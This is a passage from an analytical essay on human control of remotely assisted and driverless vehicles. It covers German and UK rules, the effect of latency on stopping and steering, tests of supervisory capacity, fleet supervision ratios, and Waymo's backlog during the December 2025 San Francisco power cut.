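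Other respondents challenged this distinction. The transport research company TRL pointed out that a remote assistant may "advise" a car to put itself in a minimal-risk condition. If the car can only do that by making an emergency stop, the advice looks very much like braking. Oxbotica argued that even people in the driving seat now only advise their cars. Electronics sit between the pedal and the brakes, anti-lock systems change how the brakes respond, and the car may stop by itself if the driver heads for a brick wall.

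Oxbotica's argument weakens robotaxi companies' defence that their remote staff are not in control because the software can reject what it receives. Automatic emergency braking can overrule an ordinary driver too, and nobody concludes that the driver was only an assistant. How often the software rejects input, and on what grounds, probably matters more, but outsiders do not know this.

The Law Commission conceded that the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving can blur, and called it "a matter of fact and degree" for a court to decide. Its proposals aimed to make the distinction matter less. A company running driverless vehicles would answer to the same regulator for both, and an injured person's compensation would not depend on which was happening. Criminal law would still need the distinction, because a driver can commit many offences, such as speeding, that an assistant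 cannot.

### Germany's remote drivers

Germany has gone further by regulating remote driving itself. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance from the federal transport ministry, took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It covers cars, vans, buses and lorries that a person outside the vehicle steers on public roads, within areas the authorities have approved.

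The remote person is the vehicle's legal driver for as long as they steer it or are required to, so someone who leaves the controls while the car is moving remains the driver. Remote drivers must be employees of the vehicle's keeper, at least 21 years old and physically in Germany, and they may drive only one vehicle at a time. The law firm CMS argues in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* that one person could nevertheless watch several automated vehicles, provided they actively drive only one of them at any moment.

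The ordinance sets detailed requirements for the control station, many of which replace what a driver in the seat would see, hear or feel directly. For cars and vans, the station must show at least 210 degrees of the scene ahead horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. It must play the sounds around the vehicle, and the driver must not be able to switch them off. The hand and foot controls must help the driver feel brake pressure and steering resistance. The display must also show the vehicle's path, its estimated stopping distance and the current latency.

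Drivers must also log in with a personal key and take a breath test for alcohol before their shift. Equipment at the station then continuously checks that they are in their place and paying attention. If it cannot detect the driver, the vehicle must put itself in a minimal-risk condition. If the driver is there but inattentive, the station warns them first, and the vehicle stops if they do not respond.

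Under these rules, a vehicle carrying passengers must block its own wheel and pedals unless someone on board is meant to be able to take over. A passenger could therefore sit in the driver's seat and be unable to steer. But every passenger must have an emergency stop button. On a loose reading of the direct access test, the button would put them in control, since pressing it gives the car a command that it carries out. It is more sensible to say that passengers control whether the journey continues, and the remote driver controls everything else.

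### How far the car goes before a command takes effect

Tesla's remote staff have something close to German-style access, but only as a last resort and at up to 10 miles an hour. According to the technology news site Futurism, Tesla told Senator Markey that these operators work in Austin and Palo Alto, and that their access lets the company promptly move a vehicle that is in a bad spot. Tesla would not say how often they do this, which Markey called "especially concerning" because they can drive the cars themselves.

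Waymo's remote staff guide the software, which does the driving, so they have direct access to the controls only if suggesting a path counts as giving a command. Half of them work in the Philippines, according to etn.se, a Swedish electronics news site.

A speed limit of 10 miles an hour makes sense once one works out what delay does. The distance a car covers between the appearance of a hazard and the moment the brakes begin to work is

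distance = speed × (latency + reaction time).

Latency here means the total delay the link adds in both directions. Waymo's figure for its staff abroad is 250 milliseconds. If an alert person needs another 1.5 seconds to react, the total delay is 1.75 seconds. In that time, a car going ten miles an hour (about 4.5 metres a second) travels about 7.8 metres before it starts to brake. At 50 kilometres an hour, it travels about 24 metres.

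| Speed | Driver in the seat, no link | Total latency 250 ms | Total latency 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 6.7 m | 7.8 m | 8.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 24.3 m | 27.8 m |
| 80 km/h | 33.3 m | 38.9 m | 44.4 m |

The 500-millisecond column allows for a round trip, because Waymo's figure covers only one direction and the return may take as long. Tesla's operators are in the United States and may well have a faster link.

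The link adds only about a metre at 10 miles an hour and three and a half metres at 50 kilometres an hour. That still matters, because it can be the width of a crossing. But the vehicle covers six-sevenths of the distance in the 250-millisecond column while the person reacts, and a driver in the seat needs time to react too.

The German ordinance does a similar calculation for the link alone. It sets a limit of 0.2 seconds for the time the picture takes to reach the driver plus the time the command takes to reach the vehicle. If the total rises above this, the station has to show a lower speed, at which the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

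new speed = old speed × 0.2 / latency.

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a driver travelling at 50 kilometres an hour must slow to 40, and one travelling at 80, the maximum for remote driving, must slow to 64. If the delay persists when the vehicle reaches the new speed, the station repeats the calculation from that speed. A steady delay of 0.25 seconds would therefore slow the first driver from 50 to 40, then 32, then about 26, which in effect rules out normal driving.

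### What delay does to steering

Delay affects steering differently from stopping for a hazard, because stopping takes one command while steering takes constant small corrections. If the video arrives late, the driver corrects an error that has already changed, overshoots, sees the overshoot late and corrects too far the other way, so the car starts to weave.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) found in 180 simulated runs that the effect of delay can set in abruptly. A program steered a car at a target speed of 30 kilometres an hour, using only video from a forward camera, and the researchers delayed the video by set amounts. The car completed every route with a delay of 150 milliseconds but fewer than half with 225 milliseconds. Delaying the steering commands as well made performance worse. At 30 kilometres an hour,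 a car travels only about 60 centimetres in the extra 75 milliseconds, so a calculation of stopping distance would not have predicted such a large drop in completed routes.

The driver in these runs was an automatic controller with fixed settings, which Khalil and Kwon chose so that human variation would not obscure the results. A person might slow down or learn to steer ahead of the delay, but would also react more slowly than a program, so it is hard to say which way the results would shift with a human driver. The researchers also held each delay constant and left out data loss. Delays on mobile networks often vary, and the Law Commission points to research suggesting that a varying delay can be harder to handle than a steady one.

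People do seem to struggle at similar delays, at least with small machines. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people driving a mobile robot over a delayed link. Their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds, and accuracy kept falling as the delay grew. The reported statistics imply only about ten participants, and driving a small robot is different from driving a car in traffic. These results make Germany's limit of 200 milliseconds look reasonable, but they do not show that remote driving below it is safe.

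Software can take over part of the steering to make up for the delay. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured how far a remotely driven vehicle's wheels were from the lane borders after it stopped. Without assistance, the operator failed to keep the vehicle in its lane as latency and speed rose. With the paper's system, the inner wheels were on average at least 20 centimetres inside the border in every condition tested, although each average came from only three trials.

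In one of the track tests, the operator of this system chose a heading and a speed, and software worked out a path the vehicle could follow. Shi and colleagues propose a measure based on where the software processes the human's input, and by that measure this is closer to assistance than to driving. Having less direct access to the controls helped the operator stay in the lane, so a rule that rewarded the most direct access would favour the arrangement that performed worse.

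### When the link fails

A total loss of connection takes away both the picture and the controls. This is why the Law Commission separates remote drivers who can see the road with their own eyes from those who cannot. Its proposed stricter rules apply only to drivers outside the vehicle who rely on something other than spectacles to see any safety-critical part of the scene. The Commission heard of a planned trial in which the safety driver would follow in a second car, seeing the test vehicle clearly but relying on a screen to see the road in front of it. It thought the stricter rules would cover this driver.

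Aviation rules make the same distinction. A British drone flight counts as within line of sight only if the pilot keeps the aircraft in view without binoculars or cameras and can steer it clear of people and obstacles. Under United Nations rules for remote-control parking, the driver must stay within six metres of the car, which stops if they take their hand off the device or the signal is lost.

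Stopping is harder to arrange for a vehicle that is far away and moving fast. If a car loses the link on a bend and brakes while holding its course, it could cross into oncoming traffic. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, told the Commission that a vehicle would in effect need an automated driving system to handle losing the link properly. Germany requires remotely driven vehicles to detect the loss and reach a minimal-risk condition by themselves, though it accepts a lower level of automation for this than for a self-driving car. So even when a human does all the driving, software must be able to take control if the human loses access.

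### Having the controls without knowing they are needed

The distances in the table assume that someone is watching the screen and recognises the hazard as soon as it appears. If the remote driver instead takes five seconds to react, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour with the same 250 milliseconds of latency covers about 73 metres before it responds. The link accounts for only three and a half of those metres, so a faster network would hardly help.

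The direct access test cannot capture this difference, because the driver can operate the controls throughout. The safety driver in Tempe had a working brake pedal the whole time, and the pilot of the drone that crashed near Nogales could reach the lever that was cutting off the fuel.

Remote staff who take over only as a last resort are more exposed to this problem than someone who drives the whole way. Before one of Tesla's operators can use the controls, somebody or something has to recognise that the car is in trouble. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence and no one is watching that car, the operator in Austin could take control but would not know to do so. The number of staff with such access does not measure how often they would know to use it.

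The German ordinance partly addresses this through checks that the driver is present and attentive. Such equipment detects drowsiness and wandering attention, but it can miss a driver who looks straight at a hazard without realizing they have to act. The drivers who crashed in the test-track experiment by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues were looking at the object they hit, so an attention monitor would probably have detected no problem.

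## Control as the ability to monitor and intervene

Under the supervision capacity test, a person controls a system if they can notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time, wherever they are. The 21 drivers who crashed in the test-track experiment would pass the other two tests but fail this one, because they did not realise in time that the car would not brake.

The test can also put someone in control who is not touching anything.

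### The driver coasting downhill

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an example of this in his 1978 paper *The Problem of Action*. A car is rolling downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never adjusts either. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and "in a position to do so more or less effectively". *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) defends this idea and calls guidance a passive form of control.

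Frankfurt used the car to illustrate what makes a bodily movement an action rather than something that merely happens to a person. He was not writing about safety, and "more or less effectively" would be a lax standard for granting a licence. But the example does explain how a supervisor may be in control all day without pressing any buttons.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that the driver can be satisfied with the car's speed only if he wants or intends something about its movement. In Mele's view, that desire or intention causes the driver to let the car coast, so his readiness to intervene does not explain his control by itself. Di Nucci replies that the driver does not need to intend to coast, as long as he intends to get home and would act if coasting threatened to prevent that. If Di Nucci is right, remote supervisors do not need an opinion on every lane change, as long as they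 intend to keep people safe and would notice a lane change that put someone in danger.

Frankfurt's driver is satisfied with the direction of his coasting car, so he is presumably looking through the windscreen. Many remote staff differ from him because they would not notice when they needed to intervene. An agent who sees a robotaxi only when it sends a request is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with how it drives the rest of the time.

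The coasting driver also has a simpler judgement to make, because he knows the car will hit any obstacle in its path unless he acts. The supervisor of an automated car has to judge both the obstacle and whether the software has detected it. Waiting to find out uses up the time they have to intervene.

### What a supervisor needs

"Prepared" and "in a position" are too vague for a rule. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, replace them with four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively:

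- Causal power: the person can do something that makes a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what they could do about it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Causal power excludes what the researchers call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. This finding concerns how people felt, not what they could have done. An employer who gives supervisors a button with no effect may also weaken their sense of responsibility.

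Sterz and colleagues apply the idea of self-control to the supervision of driverless fleets. If the job is so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering, the supervisor lacks self-control in the relevant sense, and the oversight becomes ineffective. Boredom is then a defect in the job as well as a failing of the worker, so a company could not answer every lapse by saying that the supervisor should have paid attention.

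Unlike the other conditions, fitting intentions are not necessary for control. Suppose a supervisor sees a car heading for a cyclist, has time to stop it and chooses not to. That person was in control, which is why people would blame them. Sterz and colleagues similarly hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are enough for moral responsibility, but that effective oversight also needs fitting intentions. The supervision capacity test corresponds to the conditions for responsibility, because it concerns what a person can do and not what they want. A licensing authority should care about both ability and intentions, since an agent whose pay depends on getting stuck cars moving quickly may be able to keep a car waiting but reluctant to do it. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time.

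In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on these conditions but divide the work into monitoring and intervention. They list three preconditions for monitoring, all about information, and two for intervention. Some of the examples below are real and others are hypothetical.

| Precondition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The relevant signs reach the person in time | A robotaxi misreads a street and sends no request |
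| Information detection | The person notices the signs | The safety driver in Tempe was looking at her phone |
| Information interpretation | The person understands what the signs mean | The drone pilot near Nogales saw the aircraft losing height but did not work out why |
| Capability of the overseer | The person has the authority, skill and willingness to act | An agent sees that a car should pull over but has no permission to order it |
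| Feasibility of the intervention | An available action would deal with the risk in this situation | A monitor has only a stop button, and the car is on a railway crossing |

The division is useful because each failure needs a different remedy. Better cameras would not have helped the Tempe driver, and an attention monitor would probably not have helped the drone pilot. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

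They also define oversight as a deliberate activity that somebody must assign to a particular person, but a person can be able to monitor and intervene without being assigned to do so. For example, a passenger who happens to see a flooded underpass ahead and presses the emergency stop in time has changed the outcome, although supervising the car was never their job. The passenger was in control during that event, but a sensible regulator would not rely on it happening again.

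### The time condition

A supervisor who has all of this can still be too late. The steps have to fit into the time that the harm takes to arrive:

noticing + understanding + deciding + transmitting + taking effect < time until harm.

Both sides start at the first sign of trouble. Transmitting covers the link in both directions, and taking effect covers what the machine does after the command arrives.

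Time also features in the literature on "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced to the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes" to influence an AI system, but acknowledges that the concept has no universally accepted definition. The inequality at least gives "adequate" a measurable meaning.

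A company can use a faster link, clearer displays and better training to shorten the time a supervisor needs to intervene. It can often gain more by increasing the time available. A slower car takes longer to reach a hazard, and a car that stops somewhere safe before it sends a request may give the supervisor minutes to respond.

Attention also takes time to recover. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, an essay from 2015, cites simulator experiments suggesting that drivers need up to 40 seconds to regain situational awareness, depending on what they were doing, such as reading or napping. A typical accident requires a reaction within one or two seconds. The 40 seconds is an upper figure from old experiments with people at the wheel, so it is not a reliable forecast for control rooms.

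### A blocked road and a running child

When the robotaxi stops at unannounced roadworks and sends a request, the agent might need 10 seconds to open the camera feeds, 20 to understand the scene and 10 to draw a path. The link would add half a second in total, so the path would reach the car after about 40 seconds. The car is standing still in a closed lane, so the wait delays the passenger but hurts nobody. The agent passes the test easily, and would still pass if the link were ten times slower.

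This result depends on where the car has stopped, since 40 seconds could be too long on a railway crossing. The result also applies only to the decision about how to get past the cones. Anything that happens while the car follows the agent's path is a new event with its own time limit.

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a child runs out from between parked cars 20 metres ahead. The car will cover that distance in 1.4 seconds. Assume, generously, that a remote supervisor is watching only this car and reacts in 1.5 seconds. If the link adds a quarter of a second in each direction, the command to brake arrives after two seconds, when the car has already passed the place where the child was.

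Someone in the driver's seat would probably fail too. Braking slows the car's approach, so distances are easier to compare than times. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared) and reaction times of 1.5 seconds for either person and 0.2 seconds for software that detects the child at once.

| Distance at which the child appears | Software | Alert driver in the seat | Alert remote supervisor |
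|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Stops in time | Hits the child before braking | Hits the child before braking |
| 40 m | Stops in time | Stops in time | Hits the child at about 17 km/h |
| 60 m | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Under these assumptions, the link affects whether the car stops in time only if the child appears between about 35 and 42 metres ahead. Both people can stop the car at longer distances, and neither can at shorter ones, although earlier braking may make the collision less severe. A supervisor who is not already watching fails to stop the car in time at all three distances.

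A remote supervisor can control a car only for certain kinds of events, at a given speed and in a given place. The same person at the same screen can control how the car gets past roadworks but not whether it hits a child who runs into the road. If a company tells a regulator that people supervise its fleet, the regulator should ask which events they supervise it for. More remote staff would not help with events like the running child, where safety depends on the software or on driving more slowly where children are likely to run out.

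A supervisor who acts early can sometimes control an event that would otherwise happen too fast for intervention. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who sees a group of preschool children approaching a self-parking car and pauses the car until they have passed. The driver does not need fast reflexes, because the children are visible well before they are in danger. A remote supervisor watching the street could likewise slow a robotaxi when children were playing on the pavement. An agent who waits for requests can do this only if the software sends one when it detects the children.

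However, a list of events can't include situations that nobody foresaw, and supervisors are there partly to handle those. A company can't show in advance that its staff will have enough time to do so. The most it can do is arrange for the system to stop safely when the situation becomes strange, which again requires the software to detect that it is strange.

### The technical supervisor in German law

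German law includes much of this test, but divides the work between the person and the vehicle. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the country's road traffic act, has contained rules for driverless vehicles since 2021. Section 1d defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate such a vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. A company or a computer program therefore cannot fill the role.

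On its own, this definition is closer to the direct access test, because it mentions only what the person can command. The provisions that help the supervisor notice and understand problems are in section 1e. It requires the vehicle to be able to drive without constant monitoring by the supervisor, recognise its own limits, and report without delay any fault that impairs its functions.

If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, it must put itself in a minimal-risk condition, then propose a manoeuvre and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge it. For some other difficulties, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle carries out by itself. The vehicle must signal with "sufficient time reserve" (*ausreichender Zeitreserve*) that it needs a decision, but the section does not give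 a number of seconds.

Section 1f requires the supervisor to assess a manoeuvre when the vehicle displays it, and to approve it if the data allow them to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. They must also deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and immediately contact the people inside if the vehicle puts itself in a minimal-risk condition.

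Nearly all these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. The same act requires more of a person in the driver's seat. Someone using an automated driving function that still requires a driver may turn their attention away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over, and must do so when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. The technical supervisor has no equivalent general duty to notice problems that the vehicle has not detected.

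It would be unfair to hold someone who isn't watching responsible for noticing errors. But if the software misreads the road with high confidence, the technical supervisor passes the direct access test and fails the supervision capacity test.

The act also requires the vehicle not to carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor specifies if it would endanger anyone, and to put itself in a minimal-risk condition instead. Liu and Xu would seem to object, since they think designs that let algorithms overrule human adjustments undermine the core of meaningful human control.

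Their objection is too broad for this case. Under the German rules, the supervisor and the passengers can deactivate the vehicle at any time. The vehicle can refuse an instruction to proceed, but it cannot refuse deactivation. The supervisor therefore has the final say on ending the journey but shares the decision to continue it. This seems sensible when the vehicle has detected a cyclist outside the supervisor's camera view. However, a vehicle that wrongly detects a danger may stay where it is until someone fetches it.

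Such a check might also have mattered in Austin, where the Waymo car passed a school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer. American companies describe their cars' ability to reject bad advice as a design feature, while Germany requires it for a vehicle to be used on the road. A legal requirement cannot guarantee, however, that a particular vehicle would have recognised the danger.

### Drones and mobile machines

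Part 107 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers most small commercial drones, requires the remote pilot in command to have "the ability to direct" the aircraft so that the flight complies with the rules. The pilot may let the drone follow a programmed route without touching the controls, much as Frankfurt's driver lets the car roll.

On its own, that clause would add little to the direct access test. But CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot, or a network of observers, must also keep the drone continuously in view unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Watching the drone gives somebody a chance to notice when the pilot needs to change its course. Part 107 therefore does more than the German act to ensure that problems are noticed, but without a waiver, every flight needs people within sight of the drone.

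The FAA has proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes this as a move from rules centred on the pilot to FAA authorisation of an organisation, which is then responsible for maintenance, safety management and oversight procedures. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), each company would have to designate an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, compliance and the adequacy of staff training. The proposal is not yet in force, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version was still under federal review.

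Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can correct a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which improves the system or the organisation over days or weeks. The title "operations supervisor" could mislead, because an operations supervisor who is responsible for training mostly does the systemic kind. That person may make many later flights safer but be unable to save a drone that is in trouble now. Saving that drone depends on the staff who oversee individual flights and on the aircraft's own equipment.

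The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers machines such as driverless tractors and warehouse vehicles. Where relevant, machines that move autonomously must have a "supervisory function" through which a person monitors them remotely, though not continuously. This function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and working area, and alert them to present or impending dangers that need their intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

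The function may allow the supervisor to act on this information only by starting or stopping the machine, or by moving it to a safe position and state so as not to increase the risk. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera. The German act is less strict about the view, and it also lets the supervisor approve or specify a manoeuvre in traffic. This extra power makes sense because stopping is usually enough for a machine in a field but not for a robotaxi in traffic.

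The regulation comes closest of the three to stating the supervision capacity test, because it ties each command to information about the machine's surroundings. But it still relies on the machine to alert the supervisor. If a driverless tractor fails to detect a worker lying in long grass, a supervisor who looks at the screen only after an alert will not see the worker either.

### Checking whether the ability is real

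Companies can easily claim that their staff are able to intervene, and regulators may find this hard to check. The ability to intervene is harder to observe than an occupied seat or a working stop button, particularly if the person has never had to use it.

The difficulty of checking whether an operator can monitor and intervene is a good reason not to accept a company's word for it, but a weaker reason to reject the test. Presence is easier to check, but that matters little if presence is not what prevents the harm. Licensing authorities also routinely judge abilities. A driving examiner cannot observe in advance how a learner will behave in an emergency, so the examiner sets tasks and watches the learner perform them.

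Some parts of the ability to monitor and intervene are easier to measure than others. Latency can be measured directly, and a company can stage a blocked road to time how long an agent takes to answer a request. Understanding is harder to measure, but a regulator could compare the agent's answers with recordings of what was in the street. In Austin, the answer was established to be wrong even though the cause of the error remains undetermined.

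Section 1g of Germany's road traffic act already requires the vehicle's keeper to store much of the data, including the number and times of approved manoeuvres, the commands sent to the vehicle from outside, and details of the connection such as latency and bandwidth. The keeper must store these data when the supervisor intervenes, when there is an accident or a near miss, when the vehicle swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, and when its operation is disrupted. The federal motor transport authority may collect them, along with the supervisor's name and proof of their qualifications, if it needs them to monitor safety.

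The list includes the time of each approval but does not expressly include the time of the vehicle's request. An inspector needs both to calculate how long the supervisor took to respond. The keeper must also store system monitoring data, which may include the time of the request.

Problems that nobody notices are a more serious difficulty. If a vehicle runs a faded stop sign and no one is coming the other way, there may be no intervention, no accident and nothing that the software flags as a near miss. A log based on interventions would make the supervision look perfect. To find such cases, someone has to review journeys in which neither the vehicle nor the supervisor reported anything wrong.

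### When stopping is the wrong command

The other objection is that a supervisor may only be able to stop the system, and stopping can cause harm, as it would for the car on the railway crossing. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* similarly argues that a car may have to decide for itself when there is no time to hand control to a person, and that braking may not be the most responsible action.

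The objection defeats any rule that equates control with a stop button, but not the supervision capacity test, which requires the person to be able to change the outcome of the event in question. Gaube and colleagues include this requirement in their concept of feasibility, because an intervention must address the risk in the current situation and may itself be risky.

Herrmann describes several alternatives to an emergency stop, using the example of a car that parks itself. The user can pause the car while children pass and then let it resume. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the user can take over and park it by hand, or let the car continue parking itself but tell it to keep further from the tree this time. Herrmann argues that such interventions should be temporary and exceptional. If people have to correct the same behaviour repeatedly, somebody should change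 the system.

More options do not always give a supervisor more control. Choosing among several commands takes time, which counts against the supervisor in the inequality, and taking over by hand over a slow link may be more dangerous than the original problem. A single emergency stop button removes the need to choose. The right set of commands therefore depends on the event, as does the ability to monitor and intervene.

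The German act avoids part of this problem by changing what deactivation means. When a supervisor deactivates a vehicle, it must put itself in a minimal-risk condition rather than simply lose power. The software therefore works out how to end the journey once the supervisor has decided that it must end.

A remote supervisor may deactivate a vehicle's driving software because it is failing. A vehicle that has mistaken the hard shoulder for a driving lane may also be wrong about where it can safely stop. Deactivation then depends on the same faulty perception, unless the vehicle has a separate system for stopping.

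## One supervisor and many systems

The estimate of 40 seconds for guiding a robotaxi round the roadworks assumed that an agent was free when the request arrived. In most fleets, agents also have other vehicles to help, so a request may have to wait, which uses up some of the time available. An agent who is able to solve the problem may therefore start too late.

The supervision ratio is the number of systems per person on duty to supervise or assist them. Waymo's figures of about 70 assistants and 3,000 cars give a ratio of about 43. This is a rough figure because some of the cars will be parked at any given time, and the 70 include a team that deals with crashes and emergency crews. Outside estimates have been far lower. According to Future Transport News, researchers from the University of Warwick told a 2025 conference that Waymo was believed to have one operator per car, and that its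 former rival Cruise had used about 1.5 per car. Some of the difference may come from counting everyone a company employs instead of only those on shift.

The same ratio of vehicles to supervisors can describe two very different jobs. A company can assign each supervisor a fixed set of vehicles, which lets the supervisor follow what they are doing. Or it can pool its staff, as Waymo does, so that whoever is free answers the next request from any vehicle. A pool handles ordinary variation in demand better, but the staff usually know nothing about a vehicle until its request appears.

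### How many robots one person can handle

Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can handle, an idea that Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in the early 2000s. A common formula is

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1.

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the person can help nine others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 10. The 1 in the formula stands for the robot the person is helping now.

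The formula assumes the robots are all alike and never need help at the same moment. It also assumes the person has no other duties and can switch between robots without stopping to work out what is going on. If any of these assumptions fails, the person can probably supervise fewer robots than the formula gives.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used simulated drones to estimate how much waiting for the operator reduces the number of drones one person can control. A drone may wait while the operator gets their bearings, finishes with another drone or fails to notice that it needs attention. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, and the operator's loss of awareness accounted for most of the delay. Even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions,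 the prediction fell by 36%.

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) describes another experiment, in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight. They did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The paper suggests that performance drops noticeably when people are busy more than about 70% of the time. The number of missiles cannot be applied to robotaxis, which need different kinds of help, but the 70% figure is a useful warning against planning to keep staff constantly busy.

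The formula gives very different results for a person who waits for requests and a person who has to notice problems. For the person who waits, a robotaxi "works alone" until it sends a request, so a ratio of 43 cars to one person may be quite comfortable. A supervisor has to keep looking even when nothing is wrong, and 43 cars are far too many for one person to spot the one that has misread a junction. If a supervisor looked at 43 camera feeds in turn, for two seconds each, each car would go unwatched for 84 seconds at a time, in which it could travel nearly 1.2 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour.

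### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

The average number of assistants who are busy at any moment is

cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request.

If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sent one request an hour and each request took 30 seconds to answer, 25 assistants would be busy on average. If each car sent six requests an hour that took 60 seconds each, the company would need 300. The fan-out formula gives the same results, expressed as cars per person.

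| Requests per car per hour | Time per request | Assistants busy on average | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 25 | 120 |
| 6 | 60 seconds | 300 | 10 |

These request rates are assumptions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Whatever the actual rates are, 70 people can give 3,000 cars an average of at most 84 seconds of help per car each hour. If the cars needed more than that, the queue would keep growing.

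A centre can also do more than the same number of people working separately. Suppose each car needs an answer after about every 25 minutes of driving, at random times and independently of the others, and that answers average 30 seconds but vary in length. If each supervisor has 43 cars of their own, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of nearly a minute and a half, and almost four in five requests arrive while that supervisor is busy. If the same 70 people share all 3,000 cars, only about one request in ten has to wait, typically for about three seconds. Sharing shortens the wait because a request can go to any free supervisor, and there is nearly always one, even when five cars would otherwise be waiting for the same person.

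On average, about 59 of the 70 staff (84%) would be busy, which is above the 70% that Cummings and Guerlain recommend. So staff may be overworked even in a pool with very short waits.

The advantage of a pool depends heavily on cars needing help at different times. When the same event stops hundreds of cars, they join one queue. If 800 cars each sent a request that took 30 seconds to handle, all at the same moment and with all 70 assistants free, the last car would wait about five and a half minutes. Cars elsewhere, including those in other cities that the same staff cover, would wait behind them.

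### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at junctions.

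Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that were recorded as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned that not all the stops involved dark signals, and that without reviewing each one it could not be sure the help had been necessary.

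Some accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), a summary of a city hearing by San Francisco's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That cannot be right if only 829 were in the area, but that many long stops would average nearly two per car.

The total work was modest. Even if every one of those 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, which Waymo's account rules out, answering them would have taken about 58 hours of staff time, enough to occupy five or six assistants if spread evenly over the 11 hours. A backlog formed anyway, so the requests must have clustered heavily in time, taken much longer than 30 seconds each, or reached far fewer available staff than the later figure of 70 suggests. Waymo has not published the data that would show which explanation is right.

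SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 911 dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, an average of five minutes each, and the agency says they were mostly time on hold. One lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

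Waymo detected dark traffic signals as early as noon and started recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. It suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the cars' requests for help began to rise sharply. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him, because a manager could have stopped new trips sooner, called in more staff or told the cars not to send the requests. The assistants could not have cleared the queue by working harder.

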